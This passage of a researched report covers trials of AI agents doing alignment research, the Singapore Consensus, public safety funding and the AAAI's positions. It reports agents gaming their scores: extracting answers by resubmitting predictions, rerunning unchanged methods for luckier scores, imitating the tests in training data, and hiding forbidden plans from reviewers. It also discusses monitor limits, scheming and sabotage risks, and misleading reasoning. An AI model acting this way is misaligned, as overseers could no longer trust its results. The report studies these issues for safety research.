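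The researchers scored each method on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero, compared with 40 percent under an ordinary average, so an agent could not score well by concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

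For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a further test that the agents had never seen. The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The most convincing check used Petri, an automated tool that puts a model in difficult situations over several turns of conversation and looks for bad behaviour. The new methods reduced almost every fault in that check too, although Chen and colleagues had not used Petri to choose them.

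For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people could not test their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest between people and AI.

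An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while a researcher at the trial's rate earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. A company can afford to test many more ideas from agents than from people, even if the agents' ideas are worse on average.

The agents mostly searched among known techniques. In the sycophancy runs, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published approach. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not affect their performance. This differs from the April result, but the trials used different models and problems, and the August agents all began with the same literature survey.

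Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the long-term plan, in which each generation of AI helps to align a more capable one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 to align, one that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

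That is a large improvement from very little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same kind of audit, which covers only those ten faults. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were about equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the model being aligned is far more capable than whoever aligns it.

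### Cheating on the score

In the April trial, the agents found several ways to get a higher score without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them ignore the weak teacher. On the programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one answer, resubmitting their predictions and comparing the scores. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and the agents found new tricks after the researchers fixed the old ones.

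For August, the researchers made cheating harder. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results, and a separate copy of Opus 4.8 compared the paper with the code. After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for signs of cheating.

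The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. Some cases involved more than one kind. In 26, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight, it tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

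This is a much better record than April's, but the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that someone noticed. Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so any kind of cheating it fails to recognize could go unnoticed at all three steps. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring or select only its best results.

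### How good AI is at research in general

Evidence from outside safety research suggests that AI systems are becoming good experimenters. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and learn from the results on eight open-ended tasks typical of frontier AI research. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so that scores would not depend on a model's programming skill. The paper used 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared models with the best expert on each task. If that expert needed 23 chip-hours to reach a result and a model needed 10, the model would be 2.3 times as efficient.

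That was the overall figure for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight or very large. By this measure, the efficiency of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results shows no such acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows towards the end, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of another may have passed the other's final score much earlier.

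TasteVal measures how well a model investigates a problem somebody else has chosen. Models seem to be worse at choosing problems themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Anthropic found that models have a similar weakness in safety research. Its TASTE benchmark, published in August 2026, contains 92 pairs of safety research proposals and the choice experienced safety researchers made in each. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with those choices 77 percent of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, that is hard to distinguish from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Newer models may do better, but a model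 that judges proposals poorly could waste a lot of labour on the wrong experiments.

Anthropic based its estimate of how much of its research Claude leads on actual work instead of a test. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, the company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant that it could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

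The 26 percent does not measure speed. If the tasks that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because checking its work takes time. Since Claude also did the rating, the trend is probably more reliable than the exact level.

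Neither the 26 percent figure nor TasteVal measures how the benefits divide between safety and capability research. A model that designs experiments twice as efficiently could in principle help both equally, but only if researchers in both fields can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Why safety research may gain less

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI systems are harder to use for safety research than for capability research. Capability researchers can usually measure what they want. They train a model, test whether it writes better software, and adjust the training. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty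 or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. Experts disagree about such judgements and can all be wrong.

Training can make an AI system's research mistakes harder to find. If people reward the system for research that looks right to them, it gets no reward for avoiding errors they cannot see, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer might not look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. Reviewers also have less time for each paper when they have hundreds of AI-written papers to check.

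Bowkis and colleagues are particularly worried about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. The model passes ten tests. A safe model would always pass each one, and a scheming model would pass each one half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent.

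Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass. A scheming model would then pass all ten with probability

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9 percent. Another thousand tests with the same possible flaw would leave the chance at 9 percent. A single test of equal quality without that flaw would cut it to about 5 percent. Copies of one AI system, trained on the same data, are likely to produce many tests with shared flaws.

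The AI systems doing safety research may themselves be untrustworthy, and a scheming model could sabotage research meant to expose it or its successor. Bowkis and colleagues mostly set this danger aside to show that the plan to automate safety research can fail even without sabotage. Under the plan, each generation of AI systems helps show that the next is safe, and the next then helps assess the one after it. A mistaken approval could therefore affect every later assessment.

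Safety experiments may also become slower. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious faults will appear only when agents work for days at a time. In 48 hours, one agent has time for at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it could not finish a single three-day experiment. Alignment research might improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

These arguments are about future systems, and nobody has yet run a trial comparing how much AI speeds up the two fields. They are still more persuasive than assuming equal gains, because every published success in automated alignment research depends on faults that somebody already knew how to measure.

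### Checking with other models

One response is to have different AI systems check the research. The August trial used separate copies of the same model. This helps against an agent that breaks the rules on its own, but it helps less against a mistake that every copy makes. A model from another company would probably share fewer blind spots. A weaker model is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, but it may not understand the work it is checking.

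AI has to do some of the checking because people cannot read everything. IT之家 reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that about 50 of those go to a person. People see about one in 2,000 flagged records, so how well this works depends on whether the monitors rank the right ones at the top.

Another method is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue over whether a piece of research is sound, and a person judges only the point that decides the argument. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge, and existing methods struggle with pieces of evidence that share the same flaws.

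Human checks on safety research done by AI systems are probably most useful now. Misaligned models often reveal what they are doing in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways, so people can catch many of the problems. That is a good reason to automate as much safety research as possible before the work becomes harder to check.

### Choosing problems with testable answers

Companies can also give agents only problems whose answers can be tested, and leave the rest to people. Wen and colleagues favour this division, and expect human researchers' main task to become designing good tests. Researchers can also use the time they save on tuning known methods to work on vaguer and riskier questions.

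How much AI agents speed up safety research depends on the share of the work that people can turn into testable problems. Suppose the agents immediately finish the testable half of the work and all the human researchers move to the other half. They finish it in half the time the whole job would have taken, so safety research as a whole is twice as fast, however good the agents are. The fourfold speed-up needed in the example at the start of this section would be possible only if at most a quarter of the work still depended on people working at their old speed.

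Some people expect this limit to disappear because models that practise on testable problems will get better at everything else too. Models have already become good writers, for example, even though no formula can score good writing. Bowkis and colleagues respond that developers can train for good writing because people can recognise it, whereas people often misjudge whether a safety argument is sound.

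They suggest testing the skill on old research. An AI system would receive the notes and early results of a finished project that was not in its training data, and would have to work out what to do next or what the evidence showed. Researchers would already know how the project turned out. Chen and colleagues propose making more of the work testable by having AI turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test. Neither method helps with a fault that nobody has noticed.

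### Reserving AI labour for safety

Even if AI agents make research cheap, a company can use them and its chips to build its next product instead of working on safety. Safety research could then lose the competition for AI labour, just as OpenAI's Superalignment team lost the competition for compute. To guard against this, a company could reserve a share of its agents' working hours for safety, or let safety staff use each new model first, as Anthropic's waiting period does.

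The reserve might not need to be large. All the agents' work in the April trial cost $18,000. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so it warns that the share of compute it uses for safety does not represent its whole safety effort. But experiments on the largest models would cost far more, as would tests in which many agents work together for days.

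Reserved labour is also useful only if people can define good problems and check the results. A safety team with ten times as many agents but the same number of human reviewers might produce ten times as many papers without knowing which to trust. Some of the reserve should therefore go to building tests and repeating earlier experiments, even though that work produces fewer new methods.

### Whether a year or two would be enough

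The AI Futures Project doubts that automated research can solve alignment quickly. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this research "nebulous" and does not think the research would bring people within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

Suppose the remaining work would take six years without AI. If AI made all of it four times faster, it would take 18 months, which fits into the extra year or two that Amodei has argued for. If AI can't speed up half of the work because that half is too hard to test, the work would take at least three years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree about what the agents have achieved so far and still disagree about whether a short slowdown is enough.

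Anthropic's trials do not settle this, because they include only testable work. Lifland's doubt is reasonable, since he cares most about whether a system much more capable than people is aligned, which is among the hardest questions to test. Automated research is still worth pursuing, as it is cheap and has already reduced some known faults. But it would be risky for a company to plan on a fourfold speed-up when nobody has shown one for the work that is hardest to check.

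## The Singapore Consensus and public funding of safety research

The Singapore Consensus is an international attempt to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. Scientists, company staff and officials drew up a list of priorities in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Singapore organised the effort partly to attract public and private money to the field, but so far funding has been harder to get than agreement on the priorities.

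### Choosing the priorities

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. Another meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. Casper, Mindermann and Galeev (2026) led the writing of the new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

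The 14-member steering committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. Contributors included staff of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and a Chinese state research academy also contributed. The list of contributors includes nobody from an American government agency, xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Everyone took part as an individual, so their participation does not commit their employers.

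For the first edition, the drafters began by combining the International AI Safety Report with research agendas from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others. They then revised the draft through several rounds of written and in-person comments, looking for points with broad support. This method favours problems that established organisations have already noticed. Casper and colleagues report that contributors largely agreed on which problems matter but disagreed about how to rank them.

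### The research areas

The 2026 edition covers four areas: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience.

Risk assessment includes estimating the worst a model could do. If testers get a model to help with one kind of fraud, they know it can be at least that harmful, but a cleverer attack might have revealed something worse. Tests therefore tend to understate the worst case, and no established method gives a reliable upper limit.

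Development covers the training and design of AI systems. One of its hardest problems concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Researchers have tried to make such models unlearn dangerous knowledge permanently, but a few hundred steps of further training can defeat even the best methods. In one experiment, keeping texts about biological hazards out of the pretraining data was more than ten times as effective as methods applied after pretraining at making a model resist learning the material later. Nobody yet knows which other dangerous abilities this would work for.

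Control means monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. In experiments, models have picked an answer because the correct option was always B, but justified it with a logical argument.

Societal resilience means preparing for failures that developers do not prevent. For example, website operators need to know which agent is visiting and for whom it is acting. Credentials that show this exist, but some popular agents ignore even the standard file that websites use to turn automated visitors away.

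### What agents changed

Casper and colleagues made resilience a separate area, which it had not been in 2025, because a rise in incidents of misuse and malfunction suggested that prevention alone was not enough. They also added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, organised around ten principles. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that books flights, for instance, should not be able to delete files. Tools for some of the principles are fairly mature, but making large groups of agents behave predictably is still a research problem. For example, a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may not be safe among other self-driving cars, which drive differently from people.

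The new edition also responds to companies' use of AI to build and oversee their own models. It calls for ways to verify the AI systems that do the overseeing, and for measurements of whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capability research.

### Research that rivals can share

Boeing and Airbus compete but share information about accidents. Casper and colleagues think AI developers and governments have similar "areas of mutual interest", where a participant gives up little by sharing and everyone benefits. A filter that removes instructions for biological weapons from training data is a good example. It gives a company almost no commercial advantage, and the company is safer if its rivals use it too, because a disaster caused by any model could harm the whole industry. Other candidates are reports of serious incidents, definitions of unacceptable risk, and chips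 that can prove what a company is running without revealing its secrets.

But developers who are willing to share a filter may still not build one. Suppose a good filter would cost $5 million and save each of ten developers $2 million in expected harm. It would be worth $20 million to them together, but none would gain enough to build it alone. A government, or a fund to which all ten contribute, could pay for it.

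Some safety research is risky to share. A list of working jailbreaks helps attackers, and methods for supervising very capable systems can also help a company build them. Casper and colleagues themselves warn about the second risk. Governments have begun by cooperating on safer subjects. Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart, for instance, jointly tested whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data.

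### The call for a third

The most ambitious proposal for funding came before the first Singapore meeting. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Seven of its 25 authors later made up half of the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The Consensus nevertheless calls for more investment without naming an amount. Company staff and officials would probably have found a specific figure harder to support.

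No major company or government appears to have adopted the target by December 2026. A few months before the proposal, OpenAI pledged a smaller share, 20 percent of its existing compute. Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, less than a fifth of the proposed share. The comparison is loose because a budget also includes salaries, and because Bengio and colleagues count work that goes beyond preventing serious harm, such as work on bias and on representing different populations.

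To meet the target, a company would have to take resources from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. If safety received a third of the research compute, its share of the total would rise to about 18 percent. The company could take the extra chips from customers without changing the pace of capability research. If it took them from capability research instead, that research would slow, so safety researchers would have more time but customers would wait longer for better models.

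Gan asks whether taking compute for safety research from customers or from capability research reduces the danger more for each unit of service that customers lose. The answer depends on what happens to the research chips after the most intense period of development ends. If they can all serve customers immediately, finishing early is valuable, and the compute should come from customers unless more than about 64 percent of all compute goes to research. Above that share, cutting capability research causes less delay and becomes the better option. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so capability research would be the better source there. These results come from a scenario based on judgments about risk, but they suggest that a company could expand safety research without placing most of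 the burden on its customers.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million to fund alignment research worldwide. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences.

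The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The awards totalled £27 million and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of £450,000. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A group at Stanford is working on a training method whose results are easier to predict.

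One of the first results appeared in September 2026, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined a technique in which developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave, after pretraining and before turning it into an assistant. They hope the model will apply the principles in situations that later training does not cover.

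The researchers had models choose ships for trading voyages. They first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13 percent. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

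This is a useful warning about a technique that companies might otherwise trust too much. OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund the programme that produced it, and their contributions did not prevent an unwelcome finding in this case.

The programme's future is less clear. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced another round due to open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. University groups need more dependable funding than this to train doctoral students for several years.

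### Other programmes and the size of the sums

The institute also runs smaller programmes. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, has an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The forum chose its latest projects from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

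Philanthropists also support the public bodies that test models. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, made five grants for this purpose in the first half of 2026. It argues that regulators have the authority to test frontier models but lack the means to test for the right risks, and that governments could dismantle the institutions meant to use the results. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year.

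The table compares some of these sums with industry spending.

| Item | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million (roughly $36 million) | One round of grants, with public, company and charitable money |
| OpenAI's part of it | £5.6 million | A contribution to outside research, not OpenAI's own safety work |
| Grants for societal resilience | Up to £4 million | The most that 20 grants of £200,000 could cost |
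| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | The fund as a whole, not one year |
| IFP's proposal for the American testing centre | At least $84 million a year | A proposed budget for the whole organisation |
| Anthropic's plan for outside evaluation | At least $1 billion over five years | Expected investment in evaluation capacity, separate from Accenture's |
| AI investment worldwide in 2026 | More than $400 billion | Capital for the whole industry, including chips and data centres |

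The last figure is approximate. Casper and colleagues expect the year's AI investment to exceed the output of a top-30 national economy, and even the smallest of those produces more than $400 billion a year. The Alignment Project's budget is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. This ratio exaggerates the imbalance in research, because much of the investment pays for buildings and chips that serve customers, and because the ratio leaves out the companies' own safety teams. A fairer comparison is with the average of at least $200 million a year that Anthropic plans to spend on evaluation, which is one kind of safety work. That is more than five times what 16 or so partners gave to the Alignment Project in total.

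Hersey (2025), in *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*, reported that Bengio has called state investment in research on AI risks the "most important project for the future of humanity". Public budgets do not yet give this research anything like that priority.

### Does a list of priorities change anything?

The Consensus does not oblige anyone to fund or do the research it recommends. It is also too broad to help a funder with limited money decide what to leave out. The Alignment Project began three months after the first meeting, but this is weak evidence that the Consensus influenced it. The UK institute's own agenda was one of the sources for the Consensus's list of research, so the institute might well have funded the same projects anyway.

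Casper and colleagues tried to make the new edition more practical by sorting the priorities by policy area, so that an official responsible for biological security, for example, can now find the relevant research on one page. They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research alone will not solve the problem. The companion report on agents partly addresses this by collecting practices that developers can adopt now.

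Participating funders could go further by publishing which problems each will fund. This would make gaps obvious and two countries less likely to fund the same experiment by accident. The meetings also keep Chinese and American researchers in contact, which has some value now that President Trump has rejected cooperation with China on AI safety.

### Access to models and compute

University researchers usually cannot see how a frontier company trains its models, and they could not afford to repeat the training if they could. Baines and colleagues, for example, based the methods in their study of midtraining on public information and warned that companies may do things differently. A company can therefore dismiss the result as irrelevant to its own models, and outsiders cannot check whether it is right.

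Open-weight models are a partial answer. Baines and colleagues used several, the largest with about 110 billion parameters, and could retrain them in ways that no company would allow with its best model. Open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, which is close enough for many experiments but not for studying a danger that appears first in the newest systems.

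The Alignment Project offers grantees cloud computing and credits for commercial models. DIGIT, a technology news site, put the computing credits at up to £5 million. Shared equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each. This would be enough to repeat the agents' work in Anthropic's April trial several times, but far too little to train a frontier model. Credits for commercial models let researchers query a model but not inspect its weights or change its training.

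Secure testing infrastructure could give researchers deeper access to models. Under one design, researchers can test a model without being able to copy it, and the company cannot see the tests. According to Casper and colleagues, the methods are known to be possible, but engineers still have to build efficient systems, and people disagree about how much access each kind of test requires. Meanwhile, university researchers can benefit indirectly by working with the UK institute, whose staff have priority access to leading models.

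### Enough people to fund

More money will not help much if too few people can use it well. The Alignment Project appears to have had enough good applicants to use a modest increase. Funding all 101 shortlisted proposals at the average award would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the institute had. Some of the 41 proposals it rejected at that stage may have been weak, but reviewers had thought all of them worth a closer look.

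A very large increase in funding could be hard to spend well. At the average award, spending £1 billion would mean funding more than 2,200 projects, nearly three times as many as applied. Standards would have to fall unless the higher budget attracted many more good applicants or each project became much larger.

Funders have tried to increase the supply of researchers by recruiting from other fields, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The institute's researchers also help shortlisted applicants improve their plans. This is useful for people new to alignment but takes up the time of experts, who are already scarce. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to pay for a solution that meets a stated standard. These let a funder pay for results without guessing who will produce them. They work best where someone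 can define success in advance, a limit that AI agents also face in safety research.

The speed of funding also matters. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to its first awards, which would be more than a quarter of the time available if a dangerous capability were two years away. The Challenge Fund has a faster schedule. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the institute aims to screen a short application within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for the full one, and decide within another four. But the fund normally pays monthly in arrears after grantees meet agreed milestones, which can be hard on a small organisation without savings.

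Frontier companies can expand safety research faster than public funders can, because they already employ skilled researchers and own the models. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in November 2026 without waiting for a grant round. But a public fund can pay for independent research that a company would not choose to do.

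## The AAAI and its statements on AI safety

Funding affects what researchers work on, and so does their need for work that their peers will publish, cite and reward. Professional societies influence what qualifies. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a nonprofit scientific society, founded in 1979, whose members study AI at universities, companies and government laboratories. Its leaders published views on the risks of AI in 2009, 2023 and 2025.

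### What a professional society can do

The AAAI runs one of the world's largest AI conferences. Its website also lists a magazine, conference proceedings, about a dozen awards and a code of conduct for its events. Like other societies, it can issue public statements, and societies can generally expel members for misconduct. These powers matter most to people who need a publication or a prize. For example, a doctoral student who hopes to become a professor has good reason to choose a subject on which a leading conference invites papers.

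The AAAI cannot inspect a company, delay a launch or claim a share of a company's chips. A frontier company can train and sell a model without submitting a paper to anyone. Expulsion is a weak threat because an engineer can build AI without belonging to any society, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence has to stop practising. Some AAAI members work at companies and can argue for its views there, but they answer to managers.

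### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have paused their own research before. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of biomedical research in the United States, turned the precautions into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried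 gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without the required approval, he lost part of his NIH funding.

The scientists created the norm, but the NIH set a penalty for breaking it. Its guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, though many followed them voluntarily. This gap mattered little at first, because universities did most of the research. In AI, the same gap would cover nearly all frontier work, since companies build the leading models with their own money. A norm among AI researchers would have similar force only if another body that the companies depend on enforced it, such as a government that licenses models.

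### The 2009 panel

The AAAI had the 1975 meeting in mind when it first studied the long-term effects of AI. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel of 25 researchers, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Many of them met at Asilomar in February 2009. One of the panel's focus groups, led by David McAllester, was called "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines".

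The panel considered an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. (This is an extreme form of what people now call recursive self-improvement.) *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was generally sceptical about such an explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. The panel suggested that AI scientists explain to the public why radical outcomes were unlikely, and draw attention to nearer-term problems. But it supported more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study how likely one was.

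Despite the group's title, Horvitz and Selman's interim report contains no guidelines on the pace of research. The two chairs thought the comparison with the 1975 Asilomar meeting was limited, because biologists had needed to respond urgently to a new ability to modify genes, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own scientists often found disappointing. They admitted choosing Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting.

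Scepticism was reasonable in 2009, when AI systems could not write useful software or hold a sensible conversation. Planning to reassure the public was less reasonable, because no one had yet done the research that some panelists thought was needed to estimate the danger. Outsiders also had little to check, because the interim report mentioned a rationale for the scientists' confidence but did not explain it.

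The panel was more far-sighted about misuse. Another focus group thought that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to learn about people and organisations over long periods and then secretly carry out damaging attacks. The panelists knew of no such attacks but recommended research on defences before any occurred. Such safety work is valuable because it starts long before the dangerous capability arrives.

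In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had considered the warnings, which came from outside the field, too alarmist. Five years after the panel, many AI researchers felt differently, mainly, in Selman's view, because machine perception had finally started to work.

The panel's one lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, which grew out of the favourable response to the panel. A group of experts reports on the field for the study every five years. These reports give researchers a regular occasion to reconsider their expectations, but the study has no more authority over companies than the AAAI does.

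### The presidents' letter of 2023

Soon after the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, 19 current, incoming and past presidents of the AAAI, including Horvitz and Selman, signed a letter of their own. The AAAI published it as the view of the signatories and not necessarily of their employers.

The two letters differ most in how much they ask for. The pause letter called on developers to "immediately pause" training beyond the level of GPT-4, while the presidents offered "a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They began with benefits such as cancer screening and the prediction of protein structures, then listed concerns about errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs. They did not mention that people might lose control of AI, which many signatories of the pause letter feared.

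The presidents had requests for several groups:

- Governments should give scientists the resources to study large models, encourage risk assessment, regulate applications of AI and stop criminal uses.
- Companies should give university researchers access to their models and share information about their safety efforts.
- The AAAI and its members should expand their work on safety, reliability, ethics and the effects of AI on society, reward good work on these subjects, and add tracks on responsibility and ethics to their main conferences. (A track is a part of a conference with its own call for papers and often its own reviewers.)

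The pause letter sought more time for safety work, while the presidents tried to speed that work up. But their letter set no amounts or deadlines, so a company could support it without changing its plans. Regulating applications would also fail to address dangers that arise inside a company, as in the Hugging Face incident.

The letter's mild wording probably made it possible for 19 AAAI presidents, whose terms go back to 1980, to sign it. Wide agreement has some value because a lawmaker can quote such a letter without seeming to side with a small faction. The presidents also made one request of the AAAI itself, which could carry it out without waiting for governments or companies.

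### The 2025 panel

Francesca Rossi of IBM, then the AAAI's president, organised a larger study. Twenty-four researchers worked on 17 topics from summer 2024 and published the results in March 2025 as *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, led the chapter on ethics and safety.

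Conitzer and Russell's conclusions were far less confident than those of 2009. They said that the risks had become more urgent and that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them". They called current approaches to alignment extremely brittle. The open problems they listed included how to recognise early signs that AI systems are escaping human control, and how to assign responsibility when separate groups build the parts of a system.

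The chapter also helps explain that confidence. AI research went through several "winters", when overpromising led to disappointment and other computer scientists grew suspicious of the field. Researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took over the task. This caution protected the field's reputation, but it must also have slowed safety research, because a scientist who risks ridicule for discussing very capable AI is unlikely to spend years working out how to control it.

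Conitzer and Russell think universities have a natural role in safety research because they have no duty to shareholders. But the leading models come from companies, and it is unclear whether university researchers could study them in partnership with those companies without too great a conflict of interest.

### What the survey found

The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 responses. About 67 percent of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The table shows some of their answers on safety and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a very wide range of mental tasks. The AGI results come from The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, which does not give how many people answered those questions.

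| View | Share | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Education is a key way to make AI safer | 74.38% | probably 160 |
| Technical research is a key way to make AI safer | 71.88% | probably 160 |
| Regulation is a key way to make AI safer | 60.62% | probably 160 |
| AI ethics research has too few resources | 57.86% | probably about 160 |
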